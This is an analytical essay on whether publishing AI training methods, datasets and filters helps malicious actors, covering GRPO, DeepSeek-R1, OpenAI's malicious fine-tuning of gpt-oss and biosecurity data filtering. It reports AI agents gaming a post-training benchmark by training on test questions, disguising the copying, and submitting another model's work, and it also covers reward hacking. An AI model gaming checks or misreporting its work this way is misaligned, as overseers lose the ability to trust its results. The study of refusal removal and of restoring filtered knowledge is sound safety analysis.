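How much a lab benefits probably depends more on its experience than on its money. The same estimate suggests that OpenAI could have saved EleutherAI about two months by publishing GPT-3's training code, but Meta only about two weeks, because Meta had more engineers who had done similar work. A list of settings should likewise help newcomers more than experienced teams.

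Copying published settings can also give worse results when circumstances differ. For their LSTMs, Gundlach and colleagues started from a respected 2017 recipe that recommended dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't memorise a small dataset. They had much more text, so memorisation was no longer a problem. The model's error was 6.5 with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it. They discovered this only because they had the resources to test both.

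## Do fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning recipes help people with small budgets?

The critics' argument is weakest for post-training. DeepSeek spent $5.3 million on pre-training V3 and then released the weights, so a group that wants to improve the model at one kind of task pays only for the extra training. This makes it much harder to defend premise 2, that malicious actors lack the means to act on a recipe.

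Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that this low cost could let even individuals strengthen public models. They link this to a worry that, as AI advances, some insights could help non-experts develop dangerous capabilities. They didn't measure the effect, and they deliberately chose not to quantify the damage from the theft of any particular insight. They also point out that the spread of a technique for better medical reasoning has very different consequences from the spread of one that makes weapons easier to develop.

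### Low-rank adaptation and sexual deepfakes

One of RAND's examples is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers published in 2021 as a cheap way to fine-tune language models. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a model's weight matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has only 8 columns and A only 8 rows, the correction has about 66,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many as W. Training needs much less memory, and users can share the correction as a small file. A later version stores the unchanged weights at low precision, which saves more memory.

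The clearest harm from cheap post-training involves images. Casper and colleagues find that adapted open-weight models are the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They base this partly on work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, and they also cite 2025 research on deepfakes from the Oxford Internet Institute. LoRA, a popular method for adapting image models, can run on a good home computer.

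Premise 3, that a published recipe gives malicious actors almost no uplift, is false in this case. No reputable developer will release a model that makes sexual images of a particular person, so the usual reply, that attackers will download a better free model, doesn't work here. An abuser therefore has a reason to train such a model or to use an adaptation that another abuser has shared.

Secrecy about LoRA might not have prevented this. In 2019, researchers had published a similar method that freezes most of the model and trains small added modules. To see a reason to withhold LoRA, its inventors would also have had to foresee that people would use a method for language models to abuse image models. The case is strong evidence that cheap published methods can help malicious individuals, but weaker evidence that withholding one would have protected anyone.

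### How GRPO works

Fine-tuning on examples requires a supply of good answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning can manage with a way to check answers, which is often much easier to provide. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company taught V3's base model to reason with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. DeepSeek adopted this algorithm partly because it uses fewer resources than PPO, an older one that many companies used. One round works like this:

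1. The model produces 16 different answers to the same question.
2. A program scores every answer. It compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs a piece of code against a set of tests. The model also gets credit for setting out its answer in the required format.
3. The algorithm compares each answer's score, r, with the scores of the whole group: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
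4. It then adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then has an A of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has an A of −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its A would be 3.87, so the algorithm reinforces a correct answer most strongly when correct answers are rare.

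Two safeguards stop the weights from changing too much at once. For each answer, the algorithm tries to maximise

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

where ρ is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function limits how much the algorithm can gain by making an answer more probable. D measures how far the model has moved from an earlier version of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek published its values for both settings, 10 for ε and 0.001 for β. It also warned that a low ε can make the model worse and a high one can make training unstable, which saves other teams some trial and error.

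DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero using only this kind of reinforcement learning. It gave the model no worked solutions during this stage. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers became much longer and included more checking and changes of approach.

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing about correctness from a question if all 16 of its answers are wrong, because every answer then gets the average score. So the method needs a model that already answers correctly some of the time. If all questions were equally hard, a model that was right 15.6 per cent of the time would produce at least one correct answer in 93 per cent of groups, compared with only 24 per cent for a model that was right 1.7 per cent of the time. A published recipe therefore becomes more useful to a malicious group whenever someone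 releases a stronger base model.

### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce the finished R1, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples. It gives these costs, again assuming $2 per chip-hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
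| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total, which leaves out the cost of V3 and some preparatory experiments with a smaller model on older chips, is about 5 per cent of the price of V3's final run. A major criminal group with the $1 million budget for one operation listed in RAND's scale could pay that total three times. This training would also be easier to hide than pre-training, since R1-Zero needed 512 chips for about eight days and V3 needed four times as many for nearly two months.

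A criminal group would gain very little by repeating this work exactly, because DeepSeek also released R1 itself. The recipe would be useful only if the group wanted a skill that R1 lacks, or wanted to improve a newer base model whose developer hadn't already done so.

Distillation is even cheaper. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on roughly 800,000 examples it had collected while training R1. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, and DeepSeek trained each model on the full set two or three times. Assuming six operations per parameter per token and V3's price per operation, training a 7-billion-parameter model this way would cost roughly $600 to $900. Creating the examples would add about $10,000 at DeepSeek's level of efficiency. Many individuals could afford that, but they don't need to repeat the work because the six models are also free.

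Reinforcement learning on a very small budget has produced less impressive results. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (language models that can run programs and browse the web) ten hours on one chip to improve models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used GRPO in a third of its tasks, including the AIME mathematics test. The models it trained averaged 3.3 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 1.7 per cent before training and 29.2 per cent for the versions their developers had post-trained. Its models improved more at programming, from 12.8 to 42.4 per cent, but Rank and colleagues don't separate GRPO's contribution from that of the earlier fine-tuning.

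That was a single run of one agent, and a skilled person might have done better. But an obvious explanation is that small models rarely solve a hard problem by chance, so GRPO has few successes to reinforce. DeepSeek started with a far better model and used about 10,000 times as many chip-hours.

The leading developers now spend much more than DeepSeek did. Xiaomi's reported rate of $31,000 an hour would use up R1's entire $294,000 in less than ten hours. If further progress depends on spending at that rate, the most advanced reinforcement-learning recipes will mainly help rival labs, as pre-training recipes do. Even then, the basic algorithm will remain cheap to use on a small model.

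### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning study

In August 2025, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training the larger version, which has about 120 billion parameters, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process the researchers call malicious fine-tuning.

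The imagined adversary was much richer and more skilled than most of the malicious users in the AI companies' reports. It had technical expertise, good reinforcement-learning software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a compute budget in the millions of dollars, but it could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Some states might fit that description, and perhaps a very rich criminal group with the right staff.

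The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, as people have already done with many other open-weight models. For biology, they then used reinforcement learning to improve its answers to specialist questions and its use of a web browser. The training data came from public question sets, OpenAI's internal collections and synthetic exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they gave the model a computer terminal and 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. They blocked websites that contained solutions.

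They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. They also compared the result's biology scores with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
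|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before the extra training | Much better on many tests | Slightly better, but within the margin of error |
| o3 | One point ahead on one test and behind on OpenAI's others; about level on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | No better on any test |
| Other open-weight models | About level or slightly ahead on most tests, clearly ahead on one | Not compared |

Much of the gain in biology came from removing the model's refusals and letting it browse the web. Even after specific training for the task, the model did worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, neither it nor o3 could complete any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways of improving its hacking, including fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions, but none added more than four percentage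 points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but defenders would probably notice them on a live system.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but wouldn't advance them substantially. This conclusion helped OpenAI decide to release the model. The company had an interest in that conclusion, though SecureBio's involvement makes the biology results more credible. The researchers didn't give the other open-weight models the same training, so the comparison may have exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, and it reveals little about how dangerous the other models could become.

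### What the study implies about secret recipes

The study is unusually relevant to premise 3 because Wallace and colleagues used the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. They were in effect simulating an adversary who had one of OpenAI's secret recipes and OpenAI's staff to follow it. If even this adversary couldn't outperform o3, publishing the recipe would probably not have given a less capable group dangerous new abilities at the time.

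But gpt-oss was a poor model for measuring the recipe's full value. OpenAI had already put it through extensive reinforcement learning, so the researchers expected only targeted improvements from more. The weights probably already contained most of what the recipe could add. The recipe might have done much more for a base model with no post-training, or for an open-weight model whose developer had weaker methods. A fairer test would apply OpenAI's recipe and the best published recipe to the same base model.

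Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledged that describing their procedure could help adversaries, but judged that the benefits of transparency outweighed this risk because they gave only a high-level account. They were sensible to distinguish between revealing that a method exists and giving the details needed to use it. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold those details, so withholding them isn't good evidence of how dangerous it thought they were.

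The results are more than a year old, and those on cybersecurity are probably the most outdated. The model often failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as misjudging time limits, making mistakes with its tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. Newer models do much better at long tasks, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so an attacker can now start from a model much more capable than o3.

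It is harder to know whether extra training would still add so little. A model that no longer makes basic mistakes might benefit more from hacking practice, because its remaining failures would come from a lack of hacking skill. But its developer might already have trained it so much on hacking that an attacker could add hardly anything. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the "High" threshold, and that a series of releases could reach it without any one looking like a big step.

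### Algorithms, tasks and graders

GRPO fits on a page, and anyone can use it. A team also needs questions to train on and a reliable way to grade the answers, and these are harder to get. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through its question set. That implies about 208,000 questions, each with an answer a program could check.

Automatic grading works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can usually check whether an answer is right. For more subjective tasks, DeepSeek trained a second model to judge how helpful an answer was, using 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When DeepSeek relied on such a judge for too long, the scores kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming. That model was learning to produce answers that the judge scored highly, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek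 therefore used these scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. Publishing this advice helps anyone whose goal is hard to grade, including a fraudster who wants more persuasive messages.

OpenAI's study also suggests that specialist data is harder to obtain than the algorithm. Wallace and colleagues had one of the world's best reinforcement-learning systems, but they listed the small size and limited variety of their training sets among the study's main weaknesses. Their hacking exercises covered cryptography well but contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also thought a novice would lack the expertise to assemble some of the biology data.

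To test the model on practical biology, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down laboratory procedures they had used that weren't available online. After quality checks, 52 procedures remained, each with three questions about what might have gone wrong. A terrorist group without trained biologists would struggle to produce or check such material, even if it knew exactly how GRPO works. A state with a biological research programme could do so much more easily.

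Hacking differs from biology because a computer can often check whether an attack has worked. An attacker can set up vulnerable software on a private machine, let a model attack it thousands of times and reward each success, without an expert judging every attempt. OpenAI tried something similar with gpt-oss and it added little to the model's hacking ability, but the scarcity of expert graders is still a weaker barrier for hacking.

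For a developer deciding what to publish, these differences matter more than whether a document describes an algorithm. Describing another small improvement to GRPO would add little to what people can already read. Releasing a large set of realistic hacking exercises with automatic graders could help many more attackers, but it would also help people who train models to find and fix software flaws.

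### AI agents that do post-training

Until recently, people had to understand a post-training recipe to follow it. AI agents may change this. *PostTrainBench* (Rank et al.) gave each agent a base model, a test to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, but no training data, starter code or settings. The agents worked on four base models and seven tests, which covered mathematics, science, programming, the use of software tools, creative writing and health advice.

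In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 worked alone as an agent to improve a 4-billion-parameter Google model at programming. It searched for training data, wrote a training program and removed examples that overlapped with the test. Its first run used about 203,000 examples and ran out of time after nearly six hours. It then cut the number to 20,000, fixed a missing-file error and trained the model again on 30,000. The model's score rose from zero to 37.3 per cent. The agent's use of Claude cost $4.62, and ten hours on the chip costs at most about $30.

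The scores below are weighted averages over all the models and tests. Rank and colleagues reported those up to Claude Opus 4.6. The next two come from *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), a paper by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese universities and institutes.

| Who or what did the post-training | Score |
|---|---|
| No post-training | 7.5 |
| No post-training, but with examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
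| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| TrainExplorer, using the open-weight model GLM-5.2 | 39.0 |
| The models' original developers | 51.1 |

Agents have improved quickly, but the early gains are easy to get. Base models often fail these tests because they answer in the wrong format, and Rank and colleagues expected that just teaching them to follow instructions could raise the score to around 30. Much higher scores would probably require distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods.

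Agents do best on narrow tasks. One trained Google's 4-billion-parameter model to choose and fill in software commands correctly 89 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own post-trained version. Google wanted a model that was good at many things, while the agent only had to raise the model's score on one test. An attacker may also need only one skill, so this result is more worrying than the averages.

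*TrainExplorer* also provides a rare measurement of how much published methods help someone with a single chip. Its developers collected more than 300 papers on post-training and had an agent choose promising methods from them before it started work. On one small model, the system scored 37.8 with this planning stage and 32.5 without it. Some of this difference may have come from the planning stage making the agent consider a wider range of approaches, rather than from the papers themselves. But the language model behind the agent had probably already learned a lot about post-training from published papers, so the total contribution of publication could be much larger.

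Better data seems to matter at least as much. The older model GLM-4.7 scored 7.5 when Rank and colleagues tested it, no better than the unmodified base models. The same model scored 33.4 with ANDES, a tool that helps an agent create training examples. The two tests also used different software around the model, so data may not explain the whole difference. Most agents in Rank and colleagues' study spent their time adjusting data and settings, and very few tried reinforcement learning. Those that did used GRPO after ordinary fine-tuning, an approach that Rank and colleagues trace to DeepSeek-R1. Agents have evidently learned at least one published recipe without being given it.

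A novice would have trouble telling whether an agent had trained a model properly. Rank and colleagues found that several agents cheated by training on the test questions. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in their study, did so in 12 of 84 runs, and in one case it tried to disguise the copied questions by renaming parts of the code. Another agent abandoned its own training and submitted the developer's finished model. The researchers caught this because they had another language model inspect the work. An amateur who saw only a high score might think the model had learned a useful skill. Agents also need a test to measure the model against, and a novice may be unable to write one for a dangerous task.

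The company behind a closed agent could cut off a customer who used it to train a model for crime, but TrainExplorer's use of the open-weight GLM-5.2 suggests that this obstacle may not last. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many post-training tasks for training the agents themselves. If somebody releases the weights of an agent trained this way, people who download them will be able to get skilled help with post-training without reading a recipe.

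## What does disclosure about training data give away, and to whom?

In Dwarkesh Patel and Han's experiments, six years of improvements in training text saved more compute than six years of improvements in model design. A company that reveals its data may give away the most valuable part of its training method. Like the K2 Team, Ai2 disclosed its data sources, mixture proportions, filtering rules and the text itself, so Ai2's Olmo 3 is a good case for studying the value of each kind of disclosure.

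### From a list of sources to the text itself

Ettinger and colleagues used six kinds of text for pre-training, listed in the table below. A rival lab learns very little from this list, because most developers use the same kinds. The exception is the 238 million academic PDFs that Ai2 collected. A lab that hadn't considered this source would now know about it, but it would still have to gather the files and turn them into clean text. A malicious actor who knew which websites a developer used could plant misleading text there, but could easily guess the largest sites without the disclosure.

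The proportions reveal more, especially next to the amount of text Ai2 had available.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Share of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Papers from the arXiv repository | 21 billion | 51 billion | 0.9% |
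| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

Ai2 repeated its code about three times and its mathematical pages more than four times, while using only about half as many web tokens as it had.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe how Ai2 searches for a good mixture. It trains many very small models, each on a different mixture, and tests them on mathematics, code and general questions. For each test, it then fits the formula

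error = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₘpₘ)

where p₁ to pₘ are the shares of the m categories of text, and c and the a's are constants. A program uses these formulas to find the mixture with the lowest average predicted error, subject to a limit on how often any text may repeat. Chen and colleagues recommend training at least 3(m + 1) small models, so 24 categories require 75.

Each small model has 30 million parameters and is trained on 3 billion tokens, which would cost about 90 cents at DeepSeek-V3's pre-training price. Developers keep adding and revising data, so Chen and colleagues also simulated five rounds of changes, ending with 64 categories. Restarting the search after every change took 832 small models. Reusing earlier results reduced that to 216 and kept 95 per cent of the benefit. The computing would cost roughly $750 with restarts and $200 with reuse, although these estimates leave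 out the tests and don't account for small models' inefficient use of chips.

A model with a billion parameters learned as much from the best mixture as from text in its natural proportions, in a third of the training steps. A threefold saving is worth millions of dollars on a large run, but a rival that knows the search method can find its own mixture very cheaply. It would probably have to, because Ai2's percentages suit the text Ai2 used. Chen and colleagues found that changing the limit on repetition changed the best mixture considerably. They also found that models with 15 million or more parameters were a good guide to which mixtures would work at larger sizes, while models with only 1 million were a poor one. Such advice is more useful to a rival than the percentages, but neither helps a malicious actor who starts from a downloaded model.

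Trials for the later mid-training stage cost more. Ettinger and colleagues used 80 trial runs, typically of 10 billion tokens each, to choose five of 25 sources of mathematical text. If they used their 7-billion-parameter model, the runs would have cost about $56,000 in computing at DeepSeek's price. A small lab that copies the final list avoids most of that expense.

Publishing filtering rules saves a rival more work than publishing data proportions. Ai2 started with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple checks for spam, language and length cut them to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Ai2 then sorted the remaining documents by topic and quality, discarded the worst and repeated the best up to seven times. A newcomer who reads this account still has to process the documents but can skip many failed attempts.

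A good description can even replace a dataset. Other researchers had created SwallowMath, a dataset of mathematical web pages rewritten by a language model. Its licence was too restrictive for Ai2, which made its own version using the same prompt and a different model. In trial runs, Ai2's version raised the score on a mathematics test by 18.5 points, compared with 16 for the original, though Ai2's contained more text. Ai2 had less success recreating a programming dataset in the same way. With 5 billion tokens, its version raised a coding score by 5 points, compared with 10.3 for the original.

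Releasing the text saves a rival nearly all of this work. Most malicious actors can't afford to train on trillions of tokens, but they could search the text for personal information. Ai2 tried to prevent this by removing documents such as bank statements, which cut its collection of PDFs by 4.9 per cent.

Small, specialised datasets deserve more caution. Ai2 generated about 1.1 billion tokens of mathematical problems and solutions, and training on them with an equal amount of web text raised a model's mathematics score by 13.2 points. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on that much text would cost about $160. If somebody released a similarly small dataset for a harmful skill, almost anyone could afford to train on it.

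### Models that never learned dangerous biology

Developers can also filter training data to keep knowledge out of a model. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, to test whether leaving out text on dual-use biology (biology that could serve both medicine and weapons) would prevent the models from learning about it.

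Their filter first looked for keywords. The strictest version removed every document that contained at least two, which was 8 to 9 per cent of the total. A milder version used a small language model to check the documents flagged in the last part of the training data and restore those that seemed harmless. That model used less than 1 per cent as much compute as the training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but isn't itself dangerous. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately instead of comparing several options. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

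The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. After about 10,000 steps, the models still showed substantial resistance. Earlier attempts to suppress such knowledge after pre-training could usually be undone in a few hundred steps or fewer, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

The attack still took little training, about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost perhaps $100. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get. The text they used came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and genuinely dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. A state with a weapons programme would have that expertise, but most criminals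 wouldn't.

Filtering was much less effective when the missing information was in the prompt. The team created 1,000 questions from abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and information in the prompt.

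O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such information with a search tool could read it without a model. That is a fair point about experts, but a novice may still benefit from having a model explain a paper. Filtering therefore leaves some risk even when the model learned nothing about the subject in training.

The evidence also comes from small models and multiple-choice questions, and a larger model might relearn the material faster. Casper and colleagues report mixed results elsewhere. Filtering whole scientific fields seems to provide lasting protection, but filtering narrower scientific topics or toxic language doesn't. OpenAI's researchers found that one attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective.

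### Whether describing a filter helps someone undo it

To undo a filter, an attacker has to give the model the knowledge it lacks, and a general description of the filter doesn't provide that knowledge. The description reveals which subject is missing, but the attacker could find that out by asking the model a few questions.

The removed documents would be far more useful, because they are a ready-made collection of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code and models but withheld these documents "in an abundance of caution". This was sensible, though the case for releasing the code is less clear, since software that can recognise hazardous documents can be used to find them as well as remove them. Releasing this code probably added little risk, because the keyword filter was crude and also removed many harmless documents. A precise classifier built with help from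 weapons experts would be riskier to publish, and a developer could share it privately with other labs instead.

An attacker can also download a model trained on unfiltered data, which is easier than undoing a filter. One developer's filter therefore does little good unless other developers of strong open-weight models filter their data too, and publishing the method makes that easier.

O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering their pre-training data without explaining precisely what they removed, how they removed it, or how they judged the result. Casper and colleagues say that missing details like these make it hard to work out why one filter succeeds and another fails.

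Failures are worth publishing too. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology, expecting them to know less as a result. It often improved the filtered models' scores, possibly because the false text taught them enough about the subject to guess well. Other safety teams can avoid spending money on the same idea, and it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing it failed.

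### Specialised biological models

Premise 2, that malicious actors lack the means to act on a training recipe, is weaker for biological models, because some of them take far less compute to train than a large language model.

Evo is a model that learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models* (2025) lists 7 billion parameters and a training dataset of 300 billion tokens for the first version, where each token is one letter of DNA. It lists a dataset of 8.8 trillion tokens for the successor, Evo 2. One pass through the first dataset would take about 1.3 × 10²² operations, which would cost roughly $21,000 at DeepSeek's price. The largest K2-Horizon model needed about 170 times as much compute.

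Some biological models are expensive to train, however. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and one pass through its dataset would take about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, almost exactly as much compute as K2-Horizon, and cost about $3.5 million. So a small group with a published recipe could probably afford to train a model like the first Evo, but not the best one available. The group would also need people who understand both biology and machine learning.

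A widely discussed case from chemistry required even less. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported reversing the goal of software they used to design medicines. The software normally avoids toxic molecules. When they set it to seek toxicity instead, it proposed about 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. These included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, as well as new molecules it predicted would be more toxic than those weapons.

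Urbina and colleagues published a warning and a general account of the experiment, but left out the new molecules and some of what others would need to repeat it. They didn't make any of the molecules, some of which might have been impossible to make or less toxic than predicted. A terrorist would also still have needed ingredients, equipment and chemists. The experiment is strong evidence that a small team can do this kind of computing, but it doesn't show that the results would have helped anyone build a weapon. Leaving out the technical details also gave only limited protection, because the idea itself can be explained in a sentence.

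To reduce the risk of misuse, the developers of Evo 2 left out of its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. They then released the model's weights, so other researchers could check how well the exclusion worked.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests on the 7-billion-parameter version. The researchers trained it further on some of the missing viruses and tested whether it became better at modelling others. They also compared its predictions of mutations' effects before and after the training, and checked whether its internal workings already contained information about how harmful a virus was. Casper and colleagues cite this work as evidence that filtering a narrow scientific topic doesn't provide durable protection.

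*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models of various sizes trained on protein data that excluded all viral proteins. Filtering made the models substantially worse at three kinds of prediction about viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, while leaving their performance on other proteins largely unchanged. But further training on the missing virus families restored the lost performance for less than $80.

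The tests measured how well the models predicted properties of proteins, not whether anyone could use the predictions to create a dangerous virus. The researchers also expect the cost of restoring performance to rise with model size, so $80 isn't a reliable estimate for a model as large as Evo 2. Still, an individual could afford many times that amount.

These results seem to contradict O'Brien and colleagues' success with language models. The data is a more likely explanation for the difference than the amount of compute. The protein models received exactly the kind of sequences they had missed and had to learn only the patterns in them, while the language models had to relearn a broad field from a few hundred million tokens of text. The language models were also much larger than many of the protein models. The amounts of compute were too similar to explain the difference. The attack on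 the language models took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, and restoring the protein models took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹, less than twice as many.

### Restricting hazardous data instead of methods

The protein study supports a different kind of secrecy. Its models needed data from a particular family of viruses to model that family well, and couldn't easily learn to do so from data on other families. The researchers therefore suggest controlling access to either the models or the data needed to train them for dual-use tasks.

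A group of biosecurity researchers had already made a similar proposal in the journal *Science* in February 2026. They argued for grading biological data by risk, much as safety rules grade laboratories. Most data would stay public, and only approved users could access the small part that could most help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

Restricting sensitive biological data has a clear advantage over restricting training methods. Biological models use largely the same methods as language models, so keeping those methods secret would hold back a great deal of harmless research. The methods are also already public. New measurements of how changes to a virus affect people are much harder to replace, because someone has to do the laboratory work.

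Data restrictions could slow down vaccine developers during an outbreak, because they need some of the same measurements and might have to wait for approval to use them. Restrictions would work best on results that scientists haven't yet published, since nobody can recall data that people have already copied from public databases. They would do little to stop a state that can run its own experiments. They would most affect small groups without a laboratory, the kind that cheap training would otherwise help.

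### What the law makes public

Current disclosure laws require companies to reveal far less about their training data than Ai2 published. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, they must name the large public datasets they used, list the most heavily used web domains, and describe in general terms any licensed data, data from users and synthetic data.

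Under the Act, the summary should be broad in scope but not technically detailed, and it should respect trade secrets. The template offers only wide ranges for the total amount of text, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A rival that knew a model's size still couldn't estimate its training compute from such a range.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must cover:

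- the sources or owners of the data, and roughly how much there is
- whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- when the developer collected it
- whether and why the developer cleaned or altered it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The law has no explicit exemption for trade secrets, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that complying would reveal some of its own. But a developer can answer most of these questions without revealing the proportions of its data or its filter settings.

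A competitor might learn from the European list that a particular website or dataset was worth using, which would modestly help a small lab. The list of domains could also help someone decide where to plant misleading text, though they would probably try the most heavily used sites first anyway. These summaries give a malicious actor practically no help in training or strengthening a model, because they contain no hazardous text and no instructions for finding it. A company could reasonably object to them to protect its trade secrets, but its case for objecting on grounds of misuse would be very weak.

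These disclosures mainly help copyright owners and people who want to know whether a company used their data. They help safety auditors less, because a developer can comply with both laws without saying whether it filtered out dangerous biology data or how well the filter worked.

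## Does help to a rival lab reach malicious actors later?

What a rival lab gains from a published method often spreads beyond that lab, because the lab may use the method to train a better model and release the weights, which anyone, including malicious actors, can then download. The case against secrecy leaves out this later spread because it treats rival labs and malicious actors as separate groups.

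How much harm this indirect route does depends on timing. Attackers who take whatever is free care only about when the first lab gives away a model good enough for their purpose. Suppose lab i would release one at time tᵢ if the method stayed secret and at tᵢ′ if its inventor published it. Publication then brings the attackers' date forward by

min(tᵢ) − min(tᵢ′)

where each minimum is the earliest date among all the labs. Say that one lab would release its model in March and another in June. If the method saves only the slower lab two months, attackers gain nothing, because they still get the March model first. If it saves only the faster lab two months, they get that model in January. A method can therefore be worth a lot to a trailing lab and nothing to attackers.

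### From o1 to R1

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1. The company withheld the algorithm, training tasks and settings. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. But it announced that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model's accuracy kept rising with more of this training and more time to reason. Competitors learned that the approach worked and was worth a lot of compute.

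DeepSeek had published GRPO, an important part of the method, seven months before o1 appeared. It previewed its own reasoning model about ten weeks after o1's preview. In January 2025 it released R1, which roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming. Moonshot described a similar approach with comparable results the same week. Neither company had OpenAI's recipe, so somebody would probably have released a model like R1 within months even if DeepSeek hadn't. It's harder to say how much OpenAI's announcement sped up their work.

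Some people believe that DeepSeek copied o1 instead. Mahmood (2026), in written testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, calls R1 the product of the first widely publicised distillation attack. DeepSeek partly denied this in its paper on R1, saying that it had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs when it pre-trained the base model, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't check this without the data. Copying is unlikely to explain R1-Zero's improvement during training, because that model saw no worked solutions at that stage, but it could have helped the base model or the finished R1. Whether or not DeepSeek copied o1, it caught up without OpenAI publishing its method.

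DeepSeek then published both the recipe and the weights. The weights gave everyone the capability immediately, while the recipe helped other developers to varying degrees. Alibaba had already released the weights of a preview reasoning model in November 2024, so it would have continued without DeepSeek's help. Ai2 had fewer resources and built the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 on DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm, which presumably saved it more work. But Olmo 3 was not the best free model when it came out, so attackers gained little from the work Ai2 saved.

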